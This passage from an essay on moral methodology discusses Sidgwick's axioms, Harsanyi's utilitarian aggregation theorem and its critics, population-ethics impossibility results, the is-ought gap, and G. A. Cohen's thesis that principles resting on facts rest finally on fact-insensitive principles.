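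Hurka then applies the distinction to benevolence. If the axiom means that other people's good counts as much as one's own, other things being equal, it is plausible, and Kant, whom Sidgwick cited in its support, could accept it. But this weak version leaves room for duties not to lie or kill, so it does not yield consequentialism. To reach consequentialism, Sidgwick needs the strong version, that we must always do what is best for everyone, which would permit killing one innocent person to produce slightly greater benefits for others. Kant certainly did not accept this, and few other people find it self-evident. Hurka concludes that Sidgwick used the strong version when he drew conclusions and the weak one when he claimed that his axiom was intuitive.

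A defender of Sidgwick can answer that premises need not meet his four conditions completely. Sidgwick wrote that the conditions must be "approximately realised" if the premises are to lead to trustworthy conclusions, so he could prefer benevolence to the rule about promises because it does better on the whole. Benevolence is harder to explain away as custom, for example, since custom mostly encourages us to favour ourselves and our families. Ross's concept of pro tanto duty does not remove the difficulty about conflicts either, since someone with two such duties may still not know what to do. A utilitarian may not know either, but his uncertainty is mostly about the facts, and anyone who recognises a duty of beneficence shares it.

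The defender can also avoid equivocation by reading the axiom of benevolence only as the claim that, when we promote the good, we should aim at everyone's good. Kant could agree, since this does not rule out constraints on how we promote the good. Sidgwick would rule out such constraints separately, by arguing that no deontological rule is an axiom.

This seems a good answer to the charge of equivocation, but it makes the argument much less like geometry. As Hurka says of a similar proposal, consequentialism would then depend partly on a long critical argument against its rivals, and understanding the conclusion of such an argument isn't enough to know that it is true. Even the weaker axiom is open to dispute, because a mother will reject it if she thinks she has more reason to help her own child than a stranger's, and not just because she is better placed to help.

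### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick defended benevolence, but he also found it reasonable for a person to seek his own greatest happiness. Suppose a woman can save two strangers only by giving up her own life, and there is no life after death. She has a benevolent reason to save them and a self-interested reason not to. Sidgwick called this conflict the dualism of practical reason, and he never found a way to resolve it.

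The axiom of prudence, as Sidgwick stated it, does not produce the conflict by itself, since a utilitarian can agree that it does not matter when a pleasure occurs. The conflict requires the stronger claim that each person has ultimate reason to seek his own good. Hurka thinks Sidgwick meant the axiom to include this claim. Skelton thinks Sidgwick based it instead on the idea that the distinction between individuals is real and fundamental, so I am concerned with my own life in a way that I am not concerned with other people's. Skelton doubts that this follows, since Mother Teresa could have known that she was a separate person without caring more about herself than about others.

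By Sidgwick's own test of consistency, when two intuitions conflict, at least one of them is mistaken, but he could not tell which. Skelton suggests that Sidgwick should have become neutral about benevolence, since egoists deny its premises and he had not shown that they were more likely to be wrong. He could also have treated self-interest and benevolence as pro tanto considerations and weighed them against each other, as Ross would. But that would have left him with several principles and no rule for weighing them, which was what he disliked in ordinary morality.

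The conflict matters partly because acting for the general good is not always in one's own interest. Sidgwick observes that a utilitarian has to make greater sacrifices than ordinary morality requires, and that he also faces other people's disapproval when he breaks a commonly accepted rule for the general good. Sidgwick therefore considers whether a God who rewarded virtue after death might reconcile self-interest with the general good.

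Moore and the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad could not see how this would help. As Hurka explains their objection, egoism and utilitarianism would then recommend the same acts but still give different accounts of what makes them right. This is a good objection if egoism means that one's own happiness is the only ultimate reason for acting. But Sidgwick may have meant only that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness. That claim is consistent with benevolence, and the two conflict only because, as the world is, benevolence sometimes requires such a sacrifice. A just God could then remove the conflict by ensuring that nobody ended up worse off for doing the right thing.

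Sidgwick did not claim that the existence of such a God was self-evident. In the closing lines of *The Methods of Ethics* he asks whether we could accept an assumption of this kind because our moral beliefs would not otherwise fit together. He thought that if the natural sciences rested entirely on self-evident premises, we could reasonably demand the same of ethics. But if scientists also accept some propositions only because they are strongly inclined to believe them and cannot make sense of their other beliefs without them, it is harder to object when moral philosophers do the same.

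## Ethics from formal conditions: Harsanyi's theorem and the impossibility results

Sidgwick looked for axioms that a careful reader could see to be true. In 1899, the German mathematician David Hilbert published an account of geometry that did not require readers to see that its axioms were true. According to a well-known story, he remarked that one should be able to replace "points, lines and planes" with "tables, chairs and beer mugs" throughout. An axiom in this sense is a precise condition. Whatever satisfies the axioms also satisfies everything that follows from them, and a mathematician can work out what follows without deciding whether the axioms are true of anything.

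Economists adopted this method in social choice theory, which studies how a group should combine its members' preferences into one decision. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) describes an axiom in this field as a property that someone has argued for on normative grounds and then stated in exact mathematical terms. People adopt an axiom because it seems obviously desirable, for reasons that come from philosophy or common sense. The mathematics begins only after someone has chosen the axioms.

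### Characterisation and impossibility

Suppose two voters must choose between X and Y. We might want a voting rule to meet three conditions: it ignores which voter is which (anonymity), it ignores which option is which (neutrality), and it always picks exactly one winner. Now suppose the first voter prefers X, the second prefers Y, and the rule picks X. If the voters swap preferences, anonymity requires that X still win. But swapping the names of the options in the original case produces the same preferences, so neutrality requires that Y win. A parallel contradiction follows if the rule picks Y, so no rule meets all three conditions.

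This is a very small impossibility result. A characterisation result shows instead that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, meets a set of conditions. For example, many rules are anonymous and neutral if we allow ties, but the American mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, only simple majority voting also responds positively to voters. This third condition means that if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, it becomes the sole winner.

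The two kinds of result are closely related, because if only majority voting meets May's conditions, then adding any condition that majority voting violates produces an impossibility. Someone who likes all of May's conditions can use his theorem to argue for majority voting, but anyone who is sure that majority voting is wrong can use it to argue against at least one of the conditions.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

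The best-known characterisation result in ethics concerns utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but assumed that we should add up people's well-being. One could instead give extra weight to the worst off, for example. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for adding up well-being.

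His theorem is about prospects, which give chances of various outcomes. A ticket with a 50% chance of a holiday and a 50% chance of nothing is a prospect. According to expected utility theory, preferences between prospects should satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
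- Independence: mixing the same chance of R into both P and Q never alters which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gambles between P and R are better than Q and others are worse.

If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give outcomes utility numbers such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. To calculate a prospect's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. An outcome then has a utility of 0.7 if she is indifferent between having it for certain and having a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities,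 after the first people to prove a result of this kind.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that social preferences, meaning those of a moral observer who ranks prospects for the whole group, satisfy them too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, then so is the observer. He proved that the observer's utility W must then have the form

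W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the weight that the observer gives to it, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any comparison. Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but philosophers often read the theorem as being about what is better for each person and what is better overall.

The proof is easy to follow when there are only two people, Ann and Bob, and any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. Let (u, v) stand for an outcome in which Ann's utility is u and Bob's is v, both between 0 and 1, and let the observer's utility for (0, 0) be 0.

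1. Compare two coin tosses. One leads to (u, v) or (0, 0), and the other leads to (u, 0) or (0, v). Ann has a 50% chance of u and a 50% chance of 0 in both, and Bob has the same chances of v and 0. Both are indifferent, so the observer must be too.
2. The observer's preferences satisfy the axioms, so ½W(u, v) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(u, 0) + ½W(0, v). Since W(0, 0) is 0, W(u, v) = W(u, 0) + W(0, v).
3. Ann is indifferent between (u, 0) for certain and a prospect that gives (1, 0) with probability u and (0, 0) otherwise. Bob gets 0 either way. So the observer is indifferent as well, and W(u, 0) = u × W(1, 0). Similarly, W(0, v) = v × W(0, 1).
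4. If we call W(1, 0) Ann's weight and W(0, 1) Bob's, then W(u, v) is Ann's weight times u plus Bob's weight times v.

The first step contributes most to the result. It requires the observer to care only about each person's own chances and ignore whether Ann and Bob do well together or one does well at the other's expense.

The conditions so far allow negative weights, which would make the observer count someone's gain as a loss. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, shows which stronger conditions exclude them. If the observer must find one prospect at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. The strong Pareto condition, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, adds that he must strictly prefer the prospect if, in such a case, at least one person strictly prefers it. Every weight is then positive.

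Utilitarians also want the weights to be equal. Equal weights are meaningful only if Ann's and Bob's utilities are on a common scale, because otherwise we could double all of Ann's numbers and halve her weight without changing any verdict. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore assume that we can compare different people's well-being, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of it. On a common scale, (1, 0) is then as good as (0, 1), so the weights must be equal. Mongin notes that Harsanyi's theorem covers only one set of utility functions at a time, so the weights might change whenever people's preferences do. He proves a version with the same weights for every set, but it needs a further axiom, that the ranking of two prospects depends only on people's utilities for those two.

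The theorem also assumes that we know the probabilities. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* objects that we often have no idea what they are, so Harsanyi's utilitarianism may require more information than anyone can get.

### Equality and the toss of a coin

The conditions rule out some common views about equality, even though they seem modest. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's utilities are on a common scale and that three outcomes are possible: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). An egalitarian may think C is better than both A and B because neither person ends up with nothing. He accepts C's lower total, 0.8 instead of 1, for the sake of equality.

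Now suppose we can also toss a fair coin that gives A on heads and B on tails. If the egalitarian's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, his utility for the toss is the average of his utilities for A and B. His utility for C is higher than either, so he must prefer C to the toss. But Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from the toss (an even chance of 1 or 0) and would get only 0.4 from C. They both prefer the toss, so by the Pareto condition it is better than C.

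Giving Ann and Bob different weights does not help. If the weights are a₁ and a₂, then C is worth 0.4(a₁ + a₂) to the observer, while A is worth a₁ and B is worth a₂. The larger of a₁ and a₂ is at least half their sum, so C can't be better than both A and B. The egalitarian must give up his ranking or one of Harsanyi's conditions. Pointing out that people's own preferences often violate expected utility theory does little to help him, because he also needs a view about people whose preferences satisfy it.

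The egalitarian might reject the Pareto condition for prospects and keep it for outcomes. The toss will lead to either A or B, and he thinks both are worse than C. Ann and Bob prefer the toss only because neither of them knows who will lose. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve have argued against the condition for prospects on the ground that we should decide as we would with full information. But the egalitarian then has to refuse Ann and Bob a toss they both want, and he can't say they are mistaken about the odds.

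The American economist Peter Diamond rejected social expected utility instead. If A and B are equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing the coin is as good as choosing A. In 1967 Diamond wrote that he thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob "a fair shake", whereas choosing A gives him no chance. An egalitarian who agrees can rank the toss above C, and C above A and B. He then keeps his original ranking and respects Ann's and Bob's preferences. He has to abandon only the axioms for social preferences. Under those axioms the value of the toss is the average of the values of A and B, which cannot be higher than both.

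Harsanyi's defenders can answer that "A after a fair toss" and "A because someone favoured Ann" are different outcomes. If the first is better, the observer can prefer the toss to choosing A outright without violating the axioms. But if fair treatment benefits Bob, his utility when he loses the toss is not 0, so we have described the case wrongly. If it benefits nobody, the observer cares about something besides people's utilities, and he will sometimes violate the Pareto condition.

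Diamond's view also has a difficulty. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Someone who considers only what lies ahead must choose between A and another toss, and by Diamond's reasoning he should toss again, and do the same after every toss. He can justify stopping only if he counts the chance Bob has already had. This seems sensible to most people, but it means that what we ought to do next depends on past chances as well as the prospects we now face.

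### Is the sum a sum of well-being?

If we accept all of Harsanyi's conditions, with equal weights, the observer adds up people's utilities, whereas a utilitarian adds up their well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think utility and well-being are the same.

Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them cautious about risk. A gamble with a 50% chance of 1 unit of well-being and a 50% chance of 9 has an expected utility of ½(1 + 3) = 2. Having 4 units for certain also gives a utility of √4 = 2. They are therefore indifferent between the two, though the gamble gives 5 units on average.

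Suppose two people could have either 1 and 9 units of well-being, or 4 each. Their utilities add up to 4 either way (1 + 3 and 2 + 2), so Harsanyi's observer finds the outcomes equally good. But their well-being adds up to 10 in the unequal outcome and 8 in the equal one, so a utilitarian must prefer the unequal outcome. The observer therefore meets all of Harsanyi's conditions but is a prioritarian rather than a utilitarian. He thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

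The gamble and the distribution use the same numbers because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, Harsanyi's theorem connects the right attitude to risk in one person's life with the right attitude to inequality between people. If people should be neutral about risk to their well-being, the observer is a utilitarian, and if they should be cautious, he is a prioritarian. So Harsanyi could complete his argument by showing that a prospect is better for someone whenever it gives them more well-being on average. But this would imply that a happy person loses nothing by accepting a fair bet that will either double her well-being or reduce it to zero, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that, since the theorem and impartiality require the same attitude to risk for everyone, neutrality may be the least arbitrary choice. This argument is weak, because the same degree of caution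 for everyone would meet the conditions equally well.

Harsanyi was not convinced by the objection. In a reply that Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he complained that Sen wanted us to maximise a sum of utilities while refusing to call those utilities measures of welfare, and called this a "camouflage operation". Sen thought the disagreement was about more than what to call the utilities. If well-being has a scale of its own, it matters whether we prefer two people to have 1 and 9 units of it or 4 each.

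Weymark also made a criticism that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish from Sen's. Different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. If certain positive utilities correctly represent Ann's ranking of outcomes, then so do their squares, though we could no longer calculate the value of a prospect by averaging them. If we used the squares for everyone, the observer would add up the square roots of people's numbers and reach the same verdicts as before. So Harsanyi's formula is a simple sum partly because of how he chose to represent preferences. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains the problem in terms of ordinal and cardinal utility. Expected utility theory, as he and Sen understood it, represents only how people rank prospects, whereas utilitarians need to know how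 large the differences in well-being are.

Sen assumes that one improvement in a person's life can be twice as large as another, quite apart from anything about risk. Greaves defends Harsanyi by doubting that the word "well-being" ever had so exact a meaning. She imagines people storing cubic packages in a room, who can easily tell which package is bigger. One of them asks whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if he means twice the side length, but if he means twice the volume, the doorway needs to be only about 1.26 times as wide. Ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which he means. Similarly, when physicists adopted relativity theory, they found that Newton's word "mass" could refer to two different quantities, and textbook authors had to decide which one it would mean. In Greaves's view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a more exact meaning and then proved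 that utilitarianism is true on that meaning. She thinks he should have said that he was doing this, but that he didn't confuse two quantities.

She accepts that the theorem by itself establishes only weighted utilitarianism, and her conclusion about the word is tentative. That conclusion depends on whether anything besides risk fixes the size of a gain in well-being. One could count the smallest steps in pleasure a person can notice, or measure how fast certain neurons fire, but both methods assume that well-being consists in pleasure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the more general method of ranking exchanges. If replacing a dull job with a pleasant one does more for someone than replacing the pleasant job with an ideal one, the first gain in well-being is larger. If people can make such judgements without thinking about risk, Sen has the independent scale he needs.

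Even if Greaves is right, her answer does not change how far to favour the worse off, only whether doing so counts as utilitarian. In the example above, the observer would count the unequal outcome as giving people well-being of 1 and 3, and the equal one as giving them 2 each, so he would still find the outcomes equally good.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen in another way. They assume that a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being can extend this ranking to risky prospects without violating Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that his measure of each person's well-being must also be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for that person. Any observer who meets the conditions will therefore maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

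Sen's defenders can deny that every utilitarian could extend his ranking in this way. Suppose again that people's utility is the square root of their well-being. A coin toss will give two people either 1 unit of well-being each or 9 units each, and the alternative is 4.5 units each for certain. A utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being prefers the toss, which gives 10 units on average instead of 9. But each person's expected utility is 2 from the toss and about 2.12 (the square root of 4.5) from the certain outcome, so both prefer the certain outcome. This utilitarian must reject the Pareto condition for prospects, and Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption excludes him.

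### An impossibility theorem about populations

Harsanyi's theorem also applies only to a fixed group of people. Some choices affect how many people will ever live, and their outcomes are hard to rank. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this problem in 1984 and was especially troubled by what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

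The following theorem is closely related to one of Parfit's paradoxes and to a proof that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published in 1989. No ranking of populations meets all four of these conditions, other things being equal:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high well-being is at least as good as any population in which everyone has very low positive well-being.
- Dominance addition: a population becomes better if everyone in it becomes better off and we also add people whose lives are worth living.
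- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two populations are the same size, and one has perfect equality and also a higher total, then that one is better.
- Transitivity: if one population is better than another, and that one is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

To see why, suppose that Small in the table below is the excellent population that meets the quality condition, and that 2 is a very low level of well-being.

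| Population | People and their well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| Mixed | The same 1,000 at 101, and 199,000 others at 1 | 300,000 |
| Vast | 200,000 people at 2 | 400,000 |

Mixed is better than Small by dominance addition. Vast is better than Mixed by non-anti-egalitarianism, because it is the same size, is perfectly equal and has a higher total. So by transitivity Vast is better than Small, and Small does not meet the quality condition. No other population can meet it either, because however many people a population contains and however good their lives are, we can add enough people at level 1 to bring the average below 2 and then repeat the argument.

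People who add up well-being can reject the quality condition and accept that Vast is better than Small. People who rank populations by average well-being can reject dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 in Small to 1.5 in Mixed. But they have to say that making all the existing people better off and adding people who are glad to be alive can make things worse. A few philosophers reject transitivity, and hardly anyone wants to reject non-anti-egalitarianism.

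The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind. He argues that if we can't give up any of the judgements they assume, and a justified moral theory must be consistent with those judgements, then no moral theory can be justified.

### Ethics as modelling

Roussos (2022), in *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, thinks this conclusion needs another premise. He compares such theorems to models in science. A biologist might predict the number of fish in a pond with a simple equation that assumes there is no fishing and all the fish are alike. She knows both assumptions are false, but the equation may still be good enough for her purpose. Scientists even use models that contradict one another, treating water as a continuous fluid to explain waves and as a collection of particles to explain how ink spreads through it.

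In his theorems, Arrhenius represents populations as sets and considers only well-being, assuming that other things are equal. He also makes assumptions about the structure of well-being, for example that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels. Roussos accepts that the proofs are valid, but thinks they count against every moral theory only if we can learn something general about value from this simplified model. He recommends that ethicists, like scientists, test whether a result still holds when they change an unrealistic assumption. They could also build models for narrower purposes, which might help with a real decision about population without ranking every possible population.

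Arrhenius partly answers this by arguing that any reasonable theory holds that well-being matters when other things are equal, so it must be able to rank populations that differ only in well-being. This seems right for theories meant to cover every case. Someone who claims that the best outcome is always the one with the highest total well-being can't dismiss Vast and Small as too artificial. Roussos's proposal is more useful to people who never wanted a theory so broad. They still have to say in advance which cases their model is for, because otherwise they could excuse any bad verdict by saying it was only a model.

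Testing the assumptions can also show where a proof is weak. The proof about Small and Vast adds up well-being, so it assumes that well-being has units. Greaves doubts that the word originally had such a definite meaning. Similarly, someone who thinks that no series of slight differences leads from an excellent life to a dreary one can reject the theorems that assume such a series.

### Reading a proof in both directions

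Endriss and Schmidtlein quote the economist Charles Plott, who wrote that when an impossibility theorem shows our demands to be inconsistent, "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly". The quotation doesn't specify which positions to alter. Endriss and Schmidtlein propose measuring the strength of an axiom by the proportion of all conceivable rules that it excludes, and then calculating how much each axiom contributes to an impossibility. This could identify the axiom that excludes the most rules. But if that is also the axiom we are surest of, we should look for something else to give up.

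Arguments about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance can also run in either direction. In Harsanyi's second argument for utilitarianism, we imagine choosing without knowing who we will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Someone who might turn out to be Ann or Bob expects 0.5 from A and 0.4 from C, so she chooses A. Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but he thought people behind it would try to make the worst position as good as possible, which favours C. In *Original position arguments*, De Coninck and Van De Putte (2025) work out which rules for social choice an argument of this general kind can support when the choosers have no probabilities. Some well-known rules do not qualify. They point out that one could take this as a reason to reject those rules, to reject Rawls's approach to fairness, or to want a richer account of how individuals choose.

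Suppose someone is 90% confident that social preferences should satisfy expected utility theory and 90% confident in the Pareto condition, and takes it for granted that individuals satisfy the theory. She should then be at least 80% confident that both conditions hold, and so at least 80% confident that the observer must use a weighted sum. But suppose that, after thinking about A, B and C, she is 70% confident that no weighted sum is right. She must then be at least 70% confident that one or both of the conditions are false, so she can't remain 90% confident in each. The theorem doesn't determine how she should divide this doubt between them. Diamond would put most of it on social expected utility, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would put it on the Pareto condition.

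Mongin quotes the philosopher John Broome, who has done much to explain Harsanyi's work to other philosophers: "It would be remarkable if a formal argument could establish a moral theory." Broome did not think Harsanyi's theorem does so, but he thought it could help us understand utilitarianism. Before 1955, an egalitarian could say that he cared about both equality and what people want for themselves, and nobody could have shown him that C and the toss of a coin would force him to choose between them.

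## Deriving principles from higher principles and facts

Sidgwick's axioms and Harsanyi's conditions don't mention promises, lies or medical secrets. To derive a rule about such things from principles this general, people usually add facts. Ross did this when he derived the duty not to lie from the duty of fidelity and a claim about what people undertake when they enter a conversation.

### "Is" and "ought"

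In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how they deduced the second from the first. For example, someone might argue that patients don't confide in doctors who reveal secrets, so doctors ought to keep secrets. A person who doesn't care whether patients confide in doctors can accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradicting himself. To make the argument valid, we have to add a premise such as "doctors ought to do whatever is necessary for patients to confide in them", which already contains an "ought".

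In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior offered a counterexample. Tea-drinking is common in England; therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This is valid, because any statement A entails "A or B". *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma* (Beall, 2011) presents this as a dilemma. If the conclusion is an ethical statement, Prior has deduced an ethical statement from a factual one. If it is a factual statement, then together with another factual statement, "tea-drinking is not common in England", it entails the ethical statement that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

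Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics*, defends a modified form of Hume's claim. On his version, if an argument's validity depends on an "ought" in the conclusion, an "ought" must also appear in the premises. Prior's first argument would still be valid if we replaced "ought to be shot" in its conclusion with "are hedgehogs", so its validity doesn't depend on the "ought". The validity of his second argument does, but one of its premises already contains an "ought". The same restriction applies outside ethics, since nobody can deduce anything substantial about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them.

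Other logicians classify statements by what could make them false. As long as the English drink tea, no change in what people ought to do could make Prior's conclusion false, so it isn't fully ethical. It isn't purely factual either, because if the English gave up tea, its truth would depend on what people ought to do. Oddie (2017) observes in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy and Entanglement* that Prior's examples have convinced few people, though there is little agreement about what is wrong with them. Whichever diagnosis is right, an argument like Prior's could not show that we should keep our promises.

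### Cohen's argument

In "Facts and Principles" (2003), the Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related claim about what it takes for a fact to support a principle. By a principle he meant a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and by a fact any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, set out his main example, which begins with a person who accepts a principle P because of a fact F:

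- P: we should keep our promises.
- F: people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep their promises.

If we ask her why F is a reason to accept P, she might reply with a higher principle, P1, that we should help people pursue their projects. She could still accept P1 even if she decided that promises make no difference to people's projects. P1 may depend on a different fact, such as that people can be happy only if they can pursue their projects. But that fact supports P1 only because of a still higher principle, P2, that we should promote people's happiness. P2 may not depend on any fact.

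Cohen generalised this into an argument with three premises:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, which someone could still accept after denying the fact.
3. The series of explanations cannot go on without end.

He concluded that every principle that rests on facts (a fact-sensitive principle) rests finally on a principle that does not (a fact-insensitive one).

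Cohen thought it self-evident that there is always an explanation of why a ground supports what it supports, and that the first premise followed from this. To defend the second, he challenged readers to find a satisfying explanation that did not involve a further principle. He defended the third by saying that few people would believe in an infinite series of principles, and that someone who had to give reasons forever would not know why she held her principles. Mandle (2009) explains in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* that Cohen applied the thesis to anyone's principles, correct or not, provided that she clearly grasps what they are and why she holds them.

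The thesis is conditional, so it does not imply that any ultimate principle is true. It implies that facts cannot justify ultimate principles, but not that these principles are self-evident. It also leaves open how people discover their principles, and whether a principle is part of what makes a particular act right.

Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, follows David Miller in treating the higher principle as a missing premise. Suppose someone thinks selfish people should try to become less selfish, because selfishness makes it impossible to maximise utility. The fact about selfishness does not entail this alone, but seems to when combined with the principle that people should maximise utility. On this reading, Cohen's second premise is an application of Hume's point. Strictly, we also need to assume that people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to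 bring about. Cohen's promising example needs the same assumption. Even then, it yields only a pro tanto duty, since breaking a particular promise may sometimes help more people with their projects.

Cohen insisted that he was talking about grounds, not deductions. Some readers had compared him to the tortoise in a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. The tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. It then demands another premise stating that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and so on forever. *Cohen on facts and principles* (Bertram, 2003) quotes Cohen's reply that he was only asking why a fact supports a principle. That question no longer arises once we reach a principle that no fact supports.

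### When the highest principle only repeats the answer

Suppose someone thinks we should not kick dogs because dogs feel pain. If we ask why their pain is a reason, she might answer, "If dogs feel pain, we should not kick them." She could accept this principle even if she came to believe that dogs feel nothing, so it is fact-insensitive, but it only repeats what she already told us. If she says instead that we should not cause pain to anything that can feel it, we learn more, because this principle also covers cats and people.

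Kofman (2012) argues in *How Insensitive* that Cohen's thesis seems plausible because Cohen mixes these two kinds of answer. The principle "Help people to pursue their projects" explains why we should keep promises because it is more general. A conditional of the form "if F, then P" explains nothing, but it has the other features Cohen wanted, since anyone who accepts P because of F is committed to the conditional and could accept it without believing F.

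The difficulty gets worse when we state principles accurately. A promise may not bind someone who made it under duress or because they were deceived, and a trivial promise may give way to an urgent need. Kofman thinks that if we list all these conditions in the principle about promises and then look for a fact-insensitive principle above it, we will often just repeat the list with an "if" in front.

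Rawls thought that only "the conditions of our life as we know it" could justify a conception of justice, and Cohen took this to mean that even Rawls's most basic principles depended on facts. But Rawls could, without changing his view of justice, rewrite those principles in the form "if the conditions of life are like this, people ought to distribute goods in that way". He could then accept them whatever the conditions of life turned out to be.

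In *Cohen to the Rescue*, Thomas Pogge distinguishes principles that refer to facts in their content from principles that apply only if certain facts hold. "Where food is scarce, share it equally" refers to scarcity, but someone who lives where food is plentiful can accept it. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably allow fundamental principles to refer to facts in this way. If so, a fact-insensitive principle need not be short or abstract, and it may concern only creatures much like us.

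Cohen can reply that a bare conditional does not satisfy his second premise, which requires a principle that explains why the fact matters. He would ask the person who objects to kicking dogs to say more. If she has nothing more general to offer, there is no explanation of why the dogs' pain supports her view, and his first premise is false in her case. But his conclusion still holds, because the conditional does not rest on any fact. So the conclusion seems more secure than the argument for it, though it is less interesting if some ultimate principles are only ordinary rules with the circumstances written in. Bertram expects many ultimate principles to be more substantial, such as the principle that all beings with certain characteristics have a right to equal concern and respect.

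### Does the series have to end?

If every ground needs an explanation, and nothing explains itself, an ultimate principle seems to need an explanation too. Ypi (2012), in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, compares this problem to an objection Plato raised against his own theory of Forms. Large things are supposed to be large because they share in a Form, Largeness. But if Largeness is also large, we need another Form to explain what it and the other large things have in common, and then another. Similarly, Ypi thinks we need a further principle to explain why "help people to pursue their projects" supports keeping promises, and then another to explain that one.

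Johannsen answers that the fact and the higher principle explain each other's force. The fact about projects supports keeping promises because we should help people with their projects. If we ask why this principle supports keeping promises, we can point to the fact without adding anything further. We can also ask why anyone should accept the higher principle, but Cohen never claimed that every principle has a justification.

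This answer depends on treating support as a kind of deduction. In *Rescuing the Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, da Costa (2024) thinks this is a mistake. He defends Cohen with a different theory of explanation, on which we explain things by deriving many of them from a few patterns of argument.

Even if Johannsen is right, he has shown only that the series need not continue. It still might, with each principle resting on a new fact and a higher principle. Ypi thinks Cohen is not entitled to rule this out by denying that there are infinitely many principles, because he claimed to be neutral about whether principles exist objectively at all. She also points out that he allowed a critic to accept his three premises while rejecting the requirement that people clearly grasp their principles, although he had used that requirement to support the third premise.

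The requirement does seem enough to support Cohen's thesis about a person's own beliefs, since nobody can run through an endless list of reasons. But Cohen, as quoted by Bertram, also applies the thesis to "the structure of the objective truth about principles". There could be infinitely many true principles even if people cannot grasp them all. Cohen's only argument for this larger claim is that an infinite series is implausible, which will satisfy most readers but does not prove the claim.

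### Principles about how to theorise

Cohen's main target was constructivism, the view that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure selects them. In Rawls's version, people behind a veil of ignorance choose principles of justice, and they need some general knowledge of psychology and economics to do so. Cohen concluded that the principles they choose depend on facts and so cannot be fundamental.

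Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the series ends with a fact-insensitive principle, but they think it may be a principle about how to construct a theory. From the top down, their series runs roughly as follows:

1. When theorising, we should not start from assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know.
2. Nobody has a compelling proof that independent moral facts exist, or that they do not.
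3. So we should not put forward principles whose validity depends on such facts.
4. A constructivist procedure is the most appropriate way to justify principles without relying on such facts.
5. So we should act on the principles that this procedure delivers.

Statement 1 does not depend on any fact, but it does not directly tell anyone how to act. A constructivist can therefore agree with Cohen about the structure of the series and still hold that every principle that directly guides action depends on facts.

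Cohen had considered this reply and objected that Rawls's procedure treats people as free and equal, which is already a moral idea. Ronzoni and Valentini answer by imagining a group in which one member wants a social hierarchy, another wants ginger-haired people to receive more than others, and a third thinks everyone is equal. They argue that because none of the members can prove the others wrong, it would be irrational for any of them to impose their view, and they have to look for terms that each could regard as justified. On this view, treating people as equals is part of what justification means when nobody has special access to the truth.

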